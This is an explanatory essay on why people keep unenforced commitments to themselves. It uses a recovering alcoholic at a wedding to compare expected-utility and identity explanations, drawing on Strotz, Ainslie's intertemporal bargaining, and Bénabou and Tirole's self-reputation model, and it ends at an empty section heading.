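# Why people keep commitments they could break: identity and expected utility as explanations

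## The recovering alcoholic and the problem of dynamic consistency

People make commitments to themselves that nobody else enforces, such as giving up cigarettes or saving part of each month's pay. They can break these commitments at any time, and many do, but others keep them for decades. Economists have written about how people manage to keep them since the 1950s. Philosophers and psychologists have joined them, but there is no agreement on what happens in the mind of someone who does.

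The case of a recovering alcoholic illustrates the disagreement. A woman six years sober is at a friend's wedding when a waiter offers her wine. She could take a glass. She came alone, and nobody at her table knows her history. She feels quite a strong urge to drink, but she declines.

A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she expects bad consequences, above all from what a lapse would do to her own later choices, or because drinking would conflict with who she takes herself to be. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an online essay about trust between a person's earlier and later selves, uses a similar case to argue for the second explanation, on the grounds that sobriety has become part of the person's identity. Both explanations address the problem economists call dynamic consistency.

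### Plans and discounting

An agent is dynamically consistent if she carries out the plan she preferred earlier, provided she has learned nothing relevant and unforeseen since. Someone who planned a run but stays in because she has sprained an ankle is not inconsistent, but she would be if nothing unforeseen had happened and she stayed in because she now preferred the sofa.

The consequences of a drink are uncertain, so anyone who explains the refusal by consequences needs a way to weigh them. The usual one is expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats this as the orthodox standard of rational choice, where an outcome's value is its value to the agent. Suppose one drink would raise the woman's chance of a relapse, a return to her old pattern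 of drinking, by ten percentage points. If a relapse would be 1,000 units worse for her on her own scale, the added risk lowers the expected utility of the drink by 100 units, whether or not she actually relapses.

Discounting determines how much a later outcome should count against an earlier one, which the expected utility sum leaves open. An agent who discounts gives an outcome less weight the further off it is. An exponential discounter multiplies an outcome's value by the same factor for every extra day of delay.

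The economist Robert Strotz showed why exponential discounting keeps plans consistent over time. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over time, faces no risk, and may reconsider the plan at any moment. At time τ, the consumer values a plan by multiplying the utility at each date t by a weight λ(t − τ), which depends on how far off the date is, and adding up the results. As time passes, the weights shift with the present, and the consumer ranks the remaining plans by the shifted weights. The old plan stays best, whatever the details of the problem, only if the shifted weights equal the old ones multiplied by a constant, so that the ratio between the weights of any two future dates stays the same. The functions with that property have the form λ(t) = k^t, which is exponential discounting. Strotz gave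 the example of a consumer who in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958. At a constant discount rate, the two years have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so the consumer has no reason to change the division a year later.

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* summarises this as the finding that dynamically consistent agents are exactly the exponential discounters. That is a little too strong, because the result concerns weights that depend on distance from the present. Strotz allowed that a person may also care about a calendar date for its own sake, and his example was champagne on his birthday, 26 September. Such a preference does not change as the date approaches, so it does not make the person's plans inconsistent.

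People and other animals often discount steeply over short delays and only gently over long ones, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting, so their preferences can change as an outcome gets closer. Strotz did not use the term, but he singled out discount functions that overvalue the near future and thought they were very human. One of his examples was a person who decides to quit drinking after the weekend.

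The simplest hyperbolic curve divides an amount by one plus the delay:

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Say the drink at the wedding is worth 60 to the woman when she drinks it, and the benefit of staying sober is worth 100 but comes one day later.

| When she compares them | The drink | Staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| Five days before | 60/6 = 10 | 100/7 = 14.3 |
| One day before | 60/2 = 30 | 100/3 = 33.3 |
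| Twelve hours before | 60/1.5 = 40 | 100/2.5 = 40 |
| At the moment of choice | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 |

For most of the week, the recovering alcoholic prefers staying sober to drinking. Twelve hours before she could have the drink, she values the two equally, and after that she prefers to drink, though she has learned nothing new about wine or herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this reversal with two discount curves that cross when the smaller reward is close enough to be valued above the larger one.

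An exponential discounter with the same two amounts never switches her preference. If she multiplies each amount by 0.9 for every day of delay, she values sobriety more than the drink both five days ahead (53.1 to 35.4) and at the tray (90 to 60). If she multiplies by 0.5, she values the drink more at both points (1.9 to 1.6, then 60 to 50). Dynamic consistency only requires her to stick to her plan, so she is consistent even in the second case, where she makes a terrible plan to drink and follows it.

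The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who did much of the early work on hyperbolic discounting, found a substantial number of people who would take $50 at once over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. He also found that people who preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine turned down $50 in twelve months for $100 in eighteen. Since neither of those choices involved an immediate reward, the excitement of getting one cannot be the whole cause. Still, people vary widely in these experiments, most adults learn to choose consistently in most situations, and other mechanisms can produce similar answers. Craving is an obvious one when a glass of wine is in reach. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* contrasts the familiar picture of addiction, in which craving narrows or overwhelms choice, with Ainslie's view that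 an addictive habit can persist through repeated preference reversals, without any irresistible craving. Craving and preference reversal can easily operate together, and the 60/100 example requires only that preferences reverse, whatever the cause.

The shape of the curve alone is not enough to cause a reversal. Suppose the woman discounts the future only because some accident might cancel it, and she does not know how likely an accident is. If her beliefs about the accident rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one accident a day, her chance of getting a reward t days off is 1/(1 + t), which is the curve above. But five days without an accident are evidence that the risk is low. When the tray arrives, she puts her chance of getting through one more day at 6/7, so staying sober is worth 85.7 to her, more than the 60 from drinking, and she sticks to her plan. The plan in the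 table fails because the curve restarts from its steep end at every moment.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists classify agents who could foresee such a reversal by what they do about it, if anything. The standard example is Ulysses. He would most like to hear the Sirens without being tied up and then sail home, but he expects that once he hears them he will stay on their island forever. He can instead order his crew to tie him to the mast.

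The wedding has the same structure if the woman can also decline the invitation five days ahead. Declining guarantees a sober evening, but she would miss her friend's wedding, a loss of, say, 2 as she values things on that day. Her values that day are then 14.3 for going and refusing the wine, 12.3 for staying at home, and 10 for going and drinking.

A naive chooser assumes that she can follow any of these paths to the end. She picks the best one and accepts the invitation, intending to drink water. At the tray she compares 60 with 50 and takes the wine. She ends up with the outcome she ranked worst of the three when she accepted.

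A sophisticated chooser first considers what she will want when she gets there. She sees that she would take the wine, so she rules out "go and refuse", compares the remaining options and stays at home. She would have given up as much as 4.3, the difference between 14.3 and 10, to keep herself away from the tray.

Staying at home is what Strotz called precommitment, which means binding one's later choices in advance by removing options or attaching penalties. In his account, a person with foresight who cannot bind herself gives up the plan she likes best and picks the best plan she will actually follow. He called this consistent planning. If the woman is the bride's sister and cannot decently stay away, a consistent plan still includes drinking, but she expects it and can perhaps book a taxi.

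A resolute chooser goes to the wedding and refuses the wine. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay that surveys the field, takes the term from the philosopher Edward McClennen and defines a resolute agent as one who updates her beliefs but carries out a plan she chose in advance. Valued five days before the wedding, her plan yields the full 14.3, more than either of the other choosers gets. But at the tray she gives up 60 for 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this makes sense on the standard reading of such problems. If she prefers the wine, all things considered, it is unclear what it would mean for her to choose against that preference. If she cares about honouring her commitment, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and 60 and 50 were the wrong numbers. Several philosophers, including McClennen, defend resoluteness against this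 objection.

The woman's refusal at the tray does not prove that she is resolute. Suppose that taking the glass would also shake her confidence that she can refuse the next one, and that this loss is worth more than 10 to her at the moment of choice. Then the wine is no longer the better option, and a woman who simply weighs the consequences afresh at the tray will refuse it too, so an observer could not tell her from a resolute one.

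### Commitments with outside enforcement

Many people who stay sober do get outside help, and some forms of precommitment are stronger than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arrangements that make it worthwhile to cooperate later from arrangements that remove the power to do otherwise. A penalty contract is the first kind, and a locked drinks cabinet is the second if a friend keeps the key. In the example, a penalty the woman pays on the spot must exceed 10 to make her refuse the drink when the tray arrives. A penalty she pays the next day must exceed 20, because she discounts it on the same curve as everything else. Disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, instead reduces the value of the drink itself, which is 60 in the example.

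Strotz saw devices like these throughout ordinary life. He drew his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He also counted Christmas savings clubs and marrying in order to settle down as examples. He wondered why people did not bind themselves more often, and his explanation was that they are uncertain what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

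If the cabinet is locked, the woman stays sober that evening because she cannot get at the bottle, whatever her character. If drinking carries a large fine, she refuses for the same reason anyone avoids losing money. She doesn't have to hold to a commitment at the moment of choice in either case. At the wedding, the glass is in front of her and there is no fine. Only the closeness of the drink has changed since the week before, and in the table that was enough to reverse her preference. When she still refuses, either she is keeping to her earlier preference despite the reversal, or something outside the table is keeping her from preferring the wine. An account of unenforced commitment has to explain which of these happens, and how.

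The line between the two kinds of commitment is sometimes blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a promise to a worried friend as an outside arrangement, but the promise restrains only someone who hates to break promises, and the friend may never find out if it is broken. Disulfiram deters a person who has taken it from drinking, but a patient who takes it voluntarily has to keep choosing to do so. Her unenforced commitment is then to take the tablet in the morning rather than to refuse a drink in the evening. A personal rule such as "I never drink" involves no outside arrangement at all.

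### What causes the refusal, and whether it is rational

"Why does she refuse?" can be a question about the cause of her refusal or its justification. A psychologist who asks it wants to know what produced the refusal, such as a forecast, a habit, her self-image, or fear. A decision theorist usually wants to know whether refusing was rational, given what she wanted at that moment. People switch between the two questions without noticing, partly because the term "dynamic consistency" is used for both.

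*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* treats dynamic consistency as a norm, rather than as a fact about behaviour as in the definition above: a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out step by step. The norm is plausible when the agent's basic desires stay the same, she revises her beliefs in line with the evidence, and she knows that she will choose rationally whenever a choice comes up. The woman in the table doesn't meet the first condition, because her ranking of a sober evening and a drunken one reverses as the wine approaches. So the norm doesn't settle whether she should drink or refuse.

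Strotz held that it is not rational to keep following a plan just because it looked best at an earlier date, if another is better now. He guessed that most people are born with discount functions that favour the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. In some people, he thought, this training changes their tastes. Others learn to behave consistently but keep the original weighting, which occasionally leads to a binge. Either sort would behave the same way while sober, so a sober woman could be either.

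The cause of a refusal can differ from its justification. A woman may refuse a drink because she thinks of herself as a non-drinker, without weighing anything, and her life may go far better for it. Her refusal would then have an identity explanation and a consequentialist justification. Another may weigh the consequences carefully, but on the false belief that a single glass always ends in a full relapse. Expected utility would correctly explain her refusal, even though her forecast was wrong. Showing that sobriety is beneficial therefore can't establish the consequence explanation, because both women benefit but only the second refuses because of the consequences she expects. Defenders of that explanation have to identify something she expects from this one glass that matters to her as she looks at it and is large enough to outweigh drinking's lead of 60 to 50. Their main candidate is what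 drinking tonight would lead her to conclude about what she will do next time.

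## Bargaining with one's own later choices

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, argues that a recovering alcoholic who considers one drink has all her later sobriety at stake. If she takes a glass of wine at a wedding, she will have less reason to expect that she will refuse the next one, and the prospect of lasting sobriety is her main reason to refuse the first. This process, which he calls intertemporal bargaining, is meant to explain how people resist a temptation they are fully aware of without putting it out of reach or relying on a special faculty of will.

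### Tonight's drink as a precedent

The account starts from the reversal at the tray, where the woman values the drink at 60 and staying sober at 50. Ainslie treats her as a series of time-slices, each of which is the agent at one moment, with its own preferences. All of them want her to be sober in the long run, but each would rather she started tomorrow. They play an intrapersonal game, one within a single person, and their incentives resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Countries or traders who meet repeatedly can keep cooperating because each fears that the other will retaliate.

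The woman's later selves cannot punish her for drinking at the wedding, but they can stop trying to stay sober. If she drinks there, she will remember it at a party the following week, doubt that her sobriety will last, and see less point in refusing. If she foresees this at the wedding, she has a reason to refuse the wine. In Ainslie's words, the trouble with a single drink is that "it would impair the current credibility of her future sobriety".

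A personal rule such as "I never drink" determines which choices count as precedents. Drinking champagne at a wedding need not be much evidence that someone will drink beer at a barbecue, but it becomes evidence if the same rule forbids both. People need not put the rule into words, and some experience it as a fact about their character, such as "I am not the kind of person who gets drunk." Ainslie thinks such self-predictions have the most influence because a single lapse damages them most. So he can accept that the woman refuses because of who she takes herself to be, and still explain the refusal by its expected consequences, since drinking would put that view of herself at risk.

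*Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (Ainslie, 2007) illustrates the incentives with a game for a lecture audience. The lecturer goes along the rows and asks each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". Each "cooperate" earns everyone in the room a dime, and each "defect" earns a dollar only for the person who says it. He will stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. Twenty cooperators would earn everyone two dollars, but any one player does better by taking the dollar unless her choice affects the people after her. It might, because they use recent choices to guess what others will do. If nearly everyone so far has cooperated, a player has reason to fear that her defection will end the run, but if most have defected, her cooperation is unlikely to start one.

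When he tried the game on lecture audiences and residents of drug rehabilitation programmes, the social situation greatly affected their choices, and players also cared about seeing themselves as cooperative. The game therefore illustrates the incentives better than it tests whether anyone's will works this way.

### One last binge

Suppose the woman faces the same choice every evening, and values a series of evenings by adding up their discounted values. Over three evenings, drinking still has the higher total value, 110 to 108.3. Over four, sobriety does, 128.3 to 125. Drinking has a large advantage on the first evening because the drink is immediate. For each later evening, she values sobriety more, as she did before the wedding, and over four evenings these smaller advantages together outweigh the first.

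Choosing for many evenings at once doesn't help an exponential discounter resist the drink. If she prefers it tonight, she prefers it by the same ratio on every later evening, so adding more evenings doesn't change her choice.

Many economists use a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is exponential apart from an extra weight on immediate rewards. Ainslie objects that if people discount steeply to begin with, an exponential tail leaves too little value in distant rewards to outweigh a temptation. He compares an exponential and a hyperbolic curve on which a reward of 10 is worth 1 when it is ten units of time away. Three more such rewards, at intervals of ten units, bring the total to 1.11 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbolic one. With ten rewards, the hyperbolic total is 3.08, while the exponential total stays below 1.2. He concedes that a quasi-hyperbolic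 discounter who already discounted the future gently could also treat her choices as precedents.

Adding up the evenings does not solve the woman's problem, because she does not have to choose all four at once. She can drink tonight and abstain on the other three, which scores 138.3 and beats both of the consistent patterns. *On Defecting On Yourself*, an online essay, retells an example with the same structure from Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*. A sober alcoholic would much rather never drink again than go back to drinking, but he would like even more to have one final binge today and get clean tomorrow. *On Defecting On Yourself* argues that the binge makes it less plausible that he will clean up tomorrow, since his future self will behave more or less as he does now. If he will not abstain when a new year offers a fresh start, he has little reason to expect that he will on an ordinary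 day.

The exception is therefore worth 138.3 only if tonight's drink leaves the later evenings untouched. Suppose instead that they stand or fall together, so that she either stays sober on all of them or drinks on all of them. Valued from tonight, three later sober evenings are worth 78.3 and three later evenings of drinking are worth 65, a difference of 13.3. Drinking tonight gains her 10. Refusing is better only if a lapse would cut her chance of later sobriety by more than 10/13.3, or 75 percentage points. That is a lot to expect of one glass of wine, but the threshold falls as the series gets longer:

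| Evenings in the series, including tonight | Later sobriety minus later drinking, valued tonight | Drop in the chance of later sobriety that makes refusing better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | none is large enough |
| 4 | 13.3 | more than 75 points |
| 5 | 18.0 | more than 56 points |
| 7 | 26.2 | more than 38 points |
| 10 | 36.2 | more than 28 points |
| 30 | 73.0 | more than 14 points |
| 365 | 169.4 | more than 6 points |

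A woman's reason to refuse a drink tonight depends only on how much drinking it would lower her confidence that she will stay sober. A fall from 95% to 60% gives her as much reason to refuse as a fall from 40% to 5%. If she is sure that she will stay sober whatever happens tonight, or sure that she will relapse anyway, she has nothing at stake.

Ainslie makes the same point with a thought experiment called Monterosso's problem. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit, and is craving a cigarette, that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, so refusing seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. When Ainslie asked lecture audiences whether she had any incentive to refuse in either case, they answered with a resounding no. The wedding example gives the same result. Drinking comes out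 ahead by 138.3 to 128.3 if the next three evenings are sure to be sober, and by 125 to 115 if they are sure not to be.

According to *On Defecting On Yourself*, the alcoholic's only equilibria are to swear off drink forever or to give in every time. The first requires a series with no known end. If she knew when the series would end, then with three evenings left she would drink even if that made her certain to drink on the other two. On the evening before, she would foresee this, realize that refusing could not save the later evenings, and drink as well. The same reasoning would carry back to tonight. Ainslie's audience game avoids the problem because its stopping point is unpredictable, and in real life people don't know which temptation will be their last.

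There can also be more than two equilibria. A rule that allows champagne on New Year's Eve could hold too, if she believed that drinking on any other day would end it. But it is hard to keep that line from moving. If New Year's Eve is an exception, Ainslie points out, then her birthday might be one as well, or your birthday, or Saturdays. The line between some drinking and none is easier to hold because it is obvious. People often call such a line a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. An overeater has no equivalent line, because she has to eat something. Ainslie thinks this helps to explain why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while about five percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. But hunger differs from a craving for alcohol in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that the line matters.

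Strict rules can also make a lapse more damaging. Ainslie (1999), in *The Dangers of Willpower*, contrasts a person who is "just trying to cut down" with one who treats every cigarette or snack as a crucial test. The first can have a bad week without much damage to her willpower. The second has far more motivation to refuse, but if she lapses she may surrender completely, because she has lost the expectation that was holding her back. Some people limit the damage by giving up on one kind of occasion. For example, a smoker decides that she has to smoke after meals and stops trying to resist then, so that those failures don't discredit her efforts the rest of the day.

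### Experiments on choosing in series

Ainslie makes two claims that experiments can test separately. First, people choose more patiently when they choose a whole series of rewards at once (bundling). Second, they also choose more patiently when they see the present choice as a precedent for a series of choices, even though they remain free to choose differently later.

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested both with undergraduates. They first used an auction to find the smallest early sum that each student strictly preferred to a larger sum a week later. The students then faced five choices between the two sums, a week apart. One group chose each week, and another chose once, at the start, for all five weeks. Ainslie reports that a much larger proportion of students picked the larger, later sums when they chose for all five weeks together, and that the experimenters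 found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

That result supports bundling, but a student who chose for all five weeks at once could not take the early money this week and the larger sums afterwards. The experimenters had ruled out the kind of exception that the woman at the wedding can still make, and that a personal rule is supposed to prevent.

A third group of students was closer to her situation. They chose freely each week, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". They took the larger sums more often than students who heard no such suggestion, but less often than those who chose all five at once. Ainslie calls this result suggestive but hardly proof. The remark may have made students see each choice as a precedent, but it may also have hinted at which choice the experimenters thought wise.

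Rats show bundling too. Ainslie and John Monterosso (2003) had rats choose between a small amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. When the two were almost equally attractive, the rats took the larger amount more often if one choice settled the next three trials than if they chose trial by trial. The rats hadn't been taught to value patience, so culture can't be the whole explanation of the effect. Pigeons also choose more patiently when their choices are grouped, but Ainslie found no sign that they come to treat their own choices as precedents, even after they have learned some resistance to temptation. He also notes that grouping choices usually less than doubles patience in pigeons and children. Bundling therefore seems to be a basic effect of how animals add up rewards, but only people seem to keep their choices bundled on their own.

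Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010) adapted the money experiment for students, half of whom smoked. Each student first named the smallest sum in one day that they would strictly prefer to a fixed larger sum in ten days. The experimenters said they would offer this choice four to six times, two weeks apart, and offered it four times. The smokers started out somewhat less patient than the non-smokers. They became more patient when they had to make all the choices at once, and also when the experimenters told them that the present choice was the best indication of later ones. Neither change made the non-smokers more patient. Ainslie suggests that the non-smokers were already controlling their impulses and had less to gain. That is possible, but he offered the explanation after seeing the results, and an effect in both groups would have fitted better with a theory about how people in general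 control themselves.

Seeing a choice as one of a series may even weaken self-control. Some consumer researchers have proposed that people indulge more when they see a choice as the first of several similar ones, because they count on choosing better next time, as people do when they allow themselves one last binge. This suggests that thinking about later choices helps self-control only if people also believe that today's choice will affect those later ones. That belief may not be common. When Ainslie asked people trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people have poor insight into their own willpower. But if so many people deny the belief that is supposed to hold them back, his theory becomes harder to test, and some of them may be resisting in another way.

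### Resolve and suppression

In later work, Ainslie separated two ways of resisting a temptation that is already present. Suppression means keeping the drink out of mind by looking away from the tray or refusing to imagine the taste. It takes effort and rarely lasts, since the woman may start weighing the drink again as soon as she glances back at the glass. Resolve works through the bargain described above. She can look at the wine and think about it and still refuse, because she sees more at stake than one drink.

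Ainslie holds that resolve need not take effort. On his account, the more confident a recovering alcoholic is that she will not lapse, the easier it is for her to abstain. He cites Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining then takes little effort. Close decisions are tiring, and so is arguing with oneself about whether a wedding counts as an exception. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but deny that resolve can be effortless. They argue that the supposed cases are stable habits produced by earlier resolve. If they are right, a woman who has been sober for six years may have bargained with herself through the first year and relied on the resulting habit ever since.

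Other commentators questioned what resolve requires. Metcalfe and Jacobs argue in *Stress and imagining future selves* that it depends on being able to imagine one's future selves. Ainslie had applied the division between "hot", emotional thinking and "cool", reflective thinking only to suppression, but on this view it also affects resolve. In the wedding example, the later evenings can outweigh tonight's drink only if the woman can imagine them while the glass is in front of her. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, asks how she knows which method to use. A person has to notice that a situation calls for willpower, choose a suitable tactic and check that it is working, and Ainslie's theory describes the tactics but not the skill of using them.

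The commentary *Effortless Willpower?* points out that researchers often use one term for different kinds of willpower, or different terms for the same kind. Some studies have found that people who score high on self-control also succeed more often when they exert it, while others have found the opposite. Both results could be right if some questionnaires measure effortful struggle and others measure its absence.

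Ainslie (2021), responding to the 26 commentaries in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, found no apparent disagreement that people discount future rewards hyperbolically. But some commentators thought other models could yield the same predictions, for instance if people treat a delay as a risk that the reward will never come. That matters for the bargain because, as the accident-rate example showed, someone who discounts only for risk may have no reversal to overcome.

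### Evidence about later choices and causes of them

The calculation for the wedding includes any drop in the chance of later sobriety as a disadvantage of drinking. The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that a rational agent may not be entitled to include it, because tonight's choice may be evidence about later choices without causing them. If the woman takes the wine, she may learn that her resolve is weaker than she thought, but it was already that weak before the waiter arrived. Refusing would spare her this news without strengthening her resolve, so it is hard to see why she should give up 60 for 50.

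In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) states the beliefs that Ainslie's account relies on as two conditionals: if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future, and if I don't, I won't. He gives Newcomb's problem as an extreme case of acting on such beliefs. A billionaire who predicts people's choices correctly 99.9% of the time offers you Box A alone or both Box A and Box B. Box B contains $1,000. Last night he put $1 million in Box A if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever Box A contains. Someone who refuses a drink only because refusing is a good sign about their later choices seems to reason like someone who takes one box.

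The difference can decide what the woman should do. Say her chance of staying sober on the later evenings is 90% if she refuses and 50% if she drinks. Of this 40-point gap, 30 points reflect a weakness she already has, which drinking would only reveal, and the drink itself causes the other 10. Over ten evenings, refusing is the better choice only if the drop she counts is more than 28 points. She should therefore refuse if she counts the whole gap, but drink if she counts only what the drink causes. Over 62 evenings or more, the threshold falls below 10 points, so she should refuse on either view.

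Holton also worries that the evidence may be unreliable. He cites an experiment in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer if they thought that doing so indicated a strong heart. Their endurance is an unreliable sign of a strong heart if they held on only to produce that sign. Holton thinks that resisting temptation is different, because no further condition lies behind the behaviour. A person who gives to charity only to feel altruistic may not be an altruist, but a person who refrains from smoking to see herself as someone who can refrain really is refraining. This defends her refusal as evidence of what she can do, but it does not show that refusing tonight affects whether she refuses on later evenings.

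Ainslie answers that her choice does make a difference, through her expectations. The contents of the boxes were fixed last night, but her later choices are still open, and what she expects of herself will affect them. Ainslie describes a loop in which a person's present choice changes what she expects of her future choices, and that expectation changes her present choice in turn. The players in his audience game respond to one another in the same way. A defection is evidence about how the game is going, but it also changes how the game goes, because the later players see it. Likewise, when the woman is at the next party, she will remember what she chose at the wedding.

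This reply assumes that she predicts her later choices instead of making them. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes the two by the reasons a person uses. Someone who predicts that she will lose a contest relies on ordinary evidence that losing is likely. A person who resolves never to drink again and then asks what the odds are has moved from deciding to predicting, and one might accuse her of evading a choice that is hers to make. But she cannot bind herself tonight to next month's choice. As long as her preferences reverse when a drink is near, she has good reason to look at how she has chosen before.

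One lapse can cause another through habit as well as through confidence. A glass tonight may revive the routine of drinking at parties, or set off a craving that leads to another glass. Ainslie gives such effects little weight. He concludes from Monterosso's problem that the cigarette matters as a precedent, because its importance "cannot come from any physical consequences for future choices". But the angel fixes the smoker's future whatever she does, so today's cigarette cannot affect tomorrow's in any way, physical or otherwise. The thought experiment shows that the reason to refuse lies in her later choices, but not whether the cigarette would influence them through her expectations, her habits or her body.

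These causal links go some way towards answering the objection, but the link through confidence depends partly on what the woman believes. If she thinks one drink would ruin everything, a lapse may well make her give up, so she has a sound reason to refuse the wine. If she thinks she could shrug it off, she may also be right, and then she has less reason to refuse. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) looks for a reason that does not depend on such forecasts. He imagines a diner who has a rule of one glass of wine but, when the moment comes, prefers a second. He argues that keeping the rule can be rational because policies help to organise a life over time, and because the diner would later regret breaking it.

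## Reputation with oneself

For Ainslie's bargain to work, a drink at the wedding has to change what the woman expects of herself at the next party. But if she already knew how strong her will was, she would learn nothing from the drink. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) therefore assumes that people do not know how strong their will is and have to judge it from their past behaviour, much as a bank judges a borrower from past repayments. A woman who refuses a drink protects her reputation with her later selves. This is a form of self-signalling, which means choosing an act partly for what it shows you about your own character.

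### What a lapse reveals

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70% chance that she is strong-willed. In her position, a strong-willed person lapses 10% of the time and a weak-willed one 50% of the time. Out of 100 women like her, 70 are strong-willed, of whom 7 lapse, and 30 are weak-willed, of whom 15 lapse. If she lapses, she is one of the 22 who lapse, so her confidence that she is strong-willed falls to 7/22, or about 32%. If she refuses, she is one of the other 78, of whom 63 are strong-willed, so her confidence rises to 63/78, or about 81%.

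The lapse lowers her reputation with herself by 38 points, while the refusal raises it by only 11, because most people in both groups refuse at least half the time. After one lapse she needs three refusals in a row to get back above 70% (46%, 60%, then 73%). If the lapse discourages her from trying, she won't make those refusals. A very good reputation can survive one lapse, since a woman who started at 99% would fall only to 95%.

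Bénabou and Tirole assume that the woman discovers her strength of will when the craving comes but cannot recall it later. They cite research in which people's ratings of a painful medical procedure during it differed systematically from their ratings afterwards. People also like to remember themselves as stronger than they were. Actions are harder to misremember than feelings, so at the next party she relies on her record.

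The assumption about memory helps answer Bratman's objection that a refusal may be evidence of willpower without producing any. At the tray, the woman can feel how strong the craving is, so refusing tells her nothing more. Her later self, however, will have forgotten the craving and will use the record of what she did to decide whether trying is worthwhile. Refusing tonight therefore affects what she does later, whereas taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't affect what the boxes contain. Refusing can also be slightly deceptive, since a weak-willed woman may refuse so that her later self goes on thinking she might be strong.

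### When she tries and when she holds out

The players in the model are the woman's time-slices over two evenings. At the start of each evening she decides whether to try to stay sober. If she doesn't try, she drinks at once and gets a payoff of *a*. If she tries, a craving comes later. Holding out lowers her payoff by *c* at the time but brings a benefit of *B* later, while giving in brings only *b*. In the main case *b* is larger than *a*, so trying and giving in is better for her than not trying.

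She overvalues the present at both points. When deciding whether to try, she treats the immediate pleasure *a* as if it were *a*/γ. She knows γ, which is less than one. When the craving comes, she treats its discomfort *c* as if it were *c*/β, where β is her strength of will. She does not know whether β is high or low.

Say *a* is 30, *b* is 50, *B* is 100, *c* is 20 and γ is 1/2, and let β be 1/2 if she is strong-willed and 1/3 if she is weak-willed. The first condition separates the two types:

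c/β(strong) < B − b < c/β(weak)

Resisting the craving lowers a strong-willed woman's utility by 40 and a weak-willed woman's by 60. Apart from this loss, holding out is worth 50 more than giving in. On the second and last evening, neither woman has a reputation to protect, so only the strong-willed one holds out.

At the start of that evening, she does not know which type she is. If *p* is her confidence that she is strong-willed, she tries only if

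p(B − c) + (1 − p)b ≥ a/γ

The left side is her expected payoff from trying, which yields 80 if she turns out to be strong and 50 if she is weak. The right side is the pull of drinking straight away, which is 60. She therefore tries only if she is at least one-third confident that she is strong. If she is less confident than that, she won't try, although she would do better by trying even if she is weak, by 50 to 30.

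On the first evening, this gives a weak-willed woman a reason to hold out. She does so only if

c/β(weak) − (B − b) ≤ δλ(b − a)

The left side is how much worse holding out feels than giving in, which is 10. On the right, *b* − *a* is the 20 she loses the next evening if she doesn't try. She multiplies it by λ, the chance that she will remember a lapse, and by δ, an ordinary discount factor that can be set to one here. She holds out if she is at least 50% likely to remember giving in. The right side is the most her reputation can be worth to her, and it assumes that a remembered lapse would stop her from trying and that holding out would not.

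In this version of the model, strong-willed people never lapse, so if she remembers a lapse, she knows she is weak-willed. With the lapse rates in the earlier example, her confidence that she is strong-willed falls only to 32%, but that is still too low for her to try again.

Self-control then depends on a woman's confidence in her own willpower, even among women with equally weak wills. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of remembering a lapse. A weak-willed woman who starts out at least one-third confident always holds out on the first evening. One who starts at 20% holds out three times in eight, and one below about 9% never does. If the woman at 20% always held out, as a strong-willed woman would, she would learn nothing about her will from refusing. Her confidence would still be 20% the next evening and she wouldn't try, so she would have suffered the craving for nothing.

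In the model, people who are more likely to remember their lapses control themselves better. Bénabou and Tirole connect this with reports from behaviour therapists that patients indulge less when they write down each lapse. They also note that people recall their spending better when they pay by cheque than by credit card. But people would often like to forget a lapse, so they also need a reason to follow a rule about keeping records.

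When Bénabou and Tirole wrote, no study had directly tested whether self-reputation sustains personal rules. The closest they found was an experiment by Kirby and Guastello. By Bénabou and Tirole's account, just knowing that the choice would come up again led 33% of participants to switch to the larger, later sum. A hint that the present choice predicted later ones raised this to 46%, which was not a statistically significant increase, and choosing for the whole series at once raised it to 84%. The 33% is consistent with people treating a choice as a precedent, but it doesn't show that they were learning about their willpower.

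### Sobriety under outside constraints

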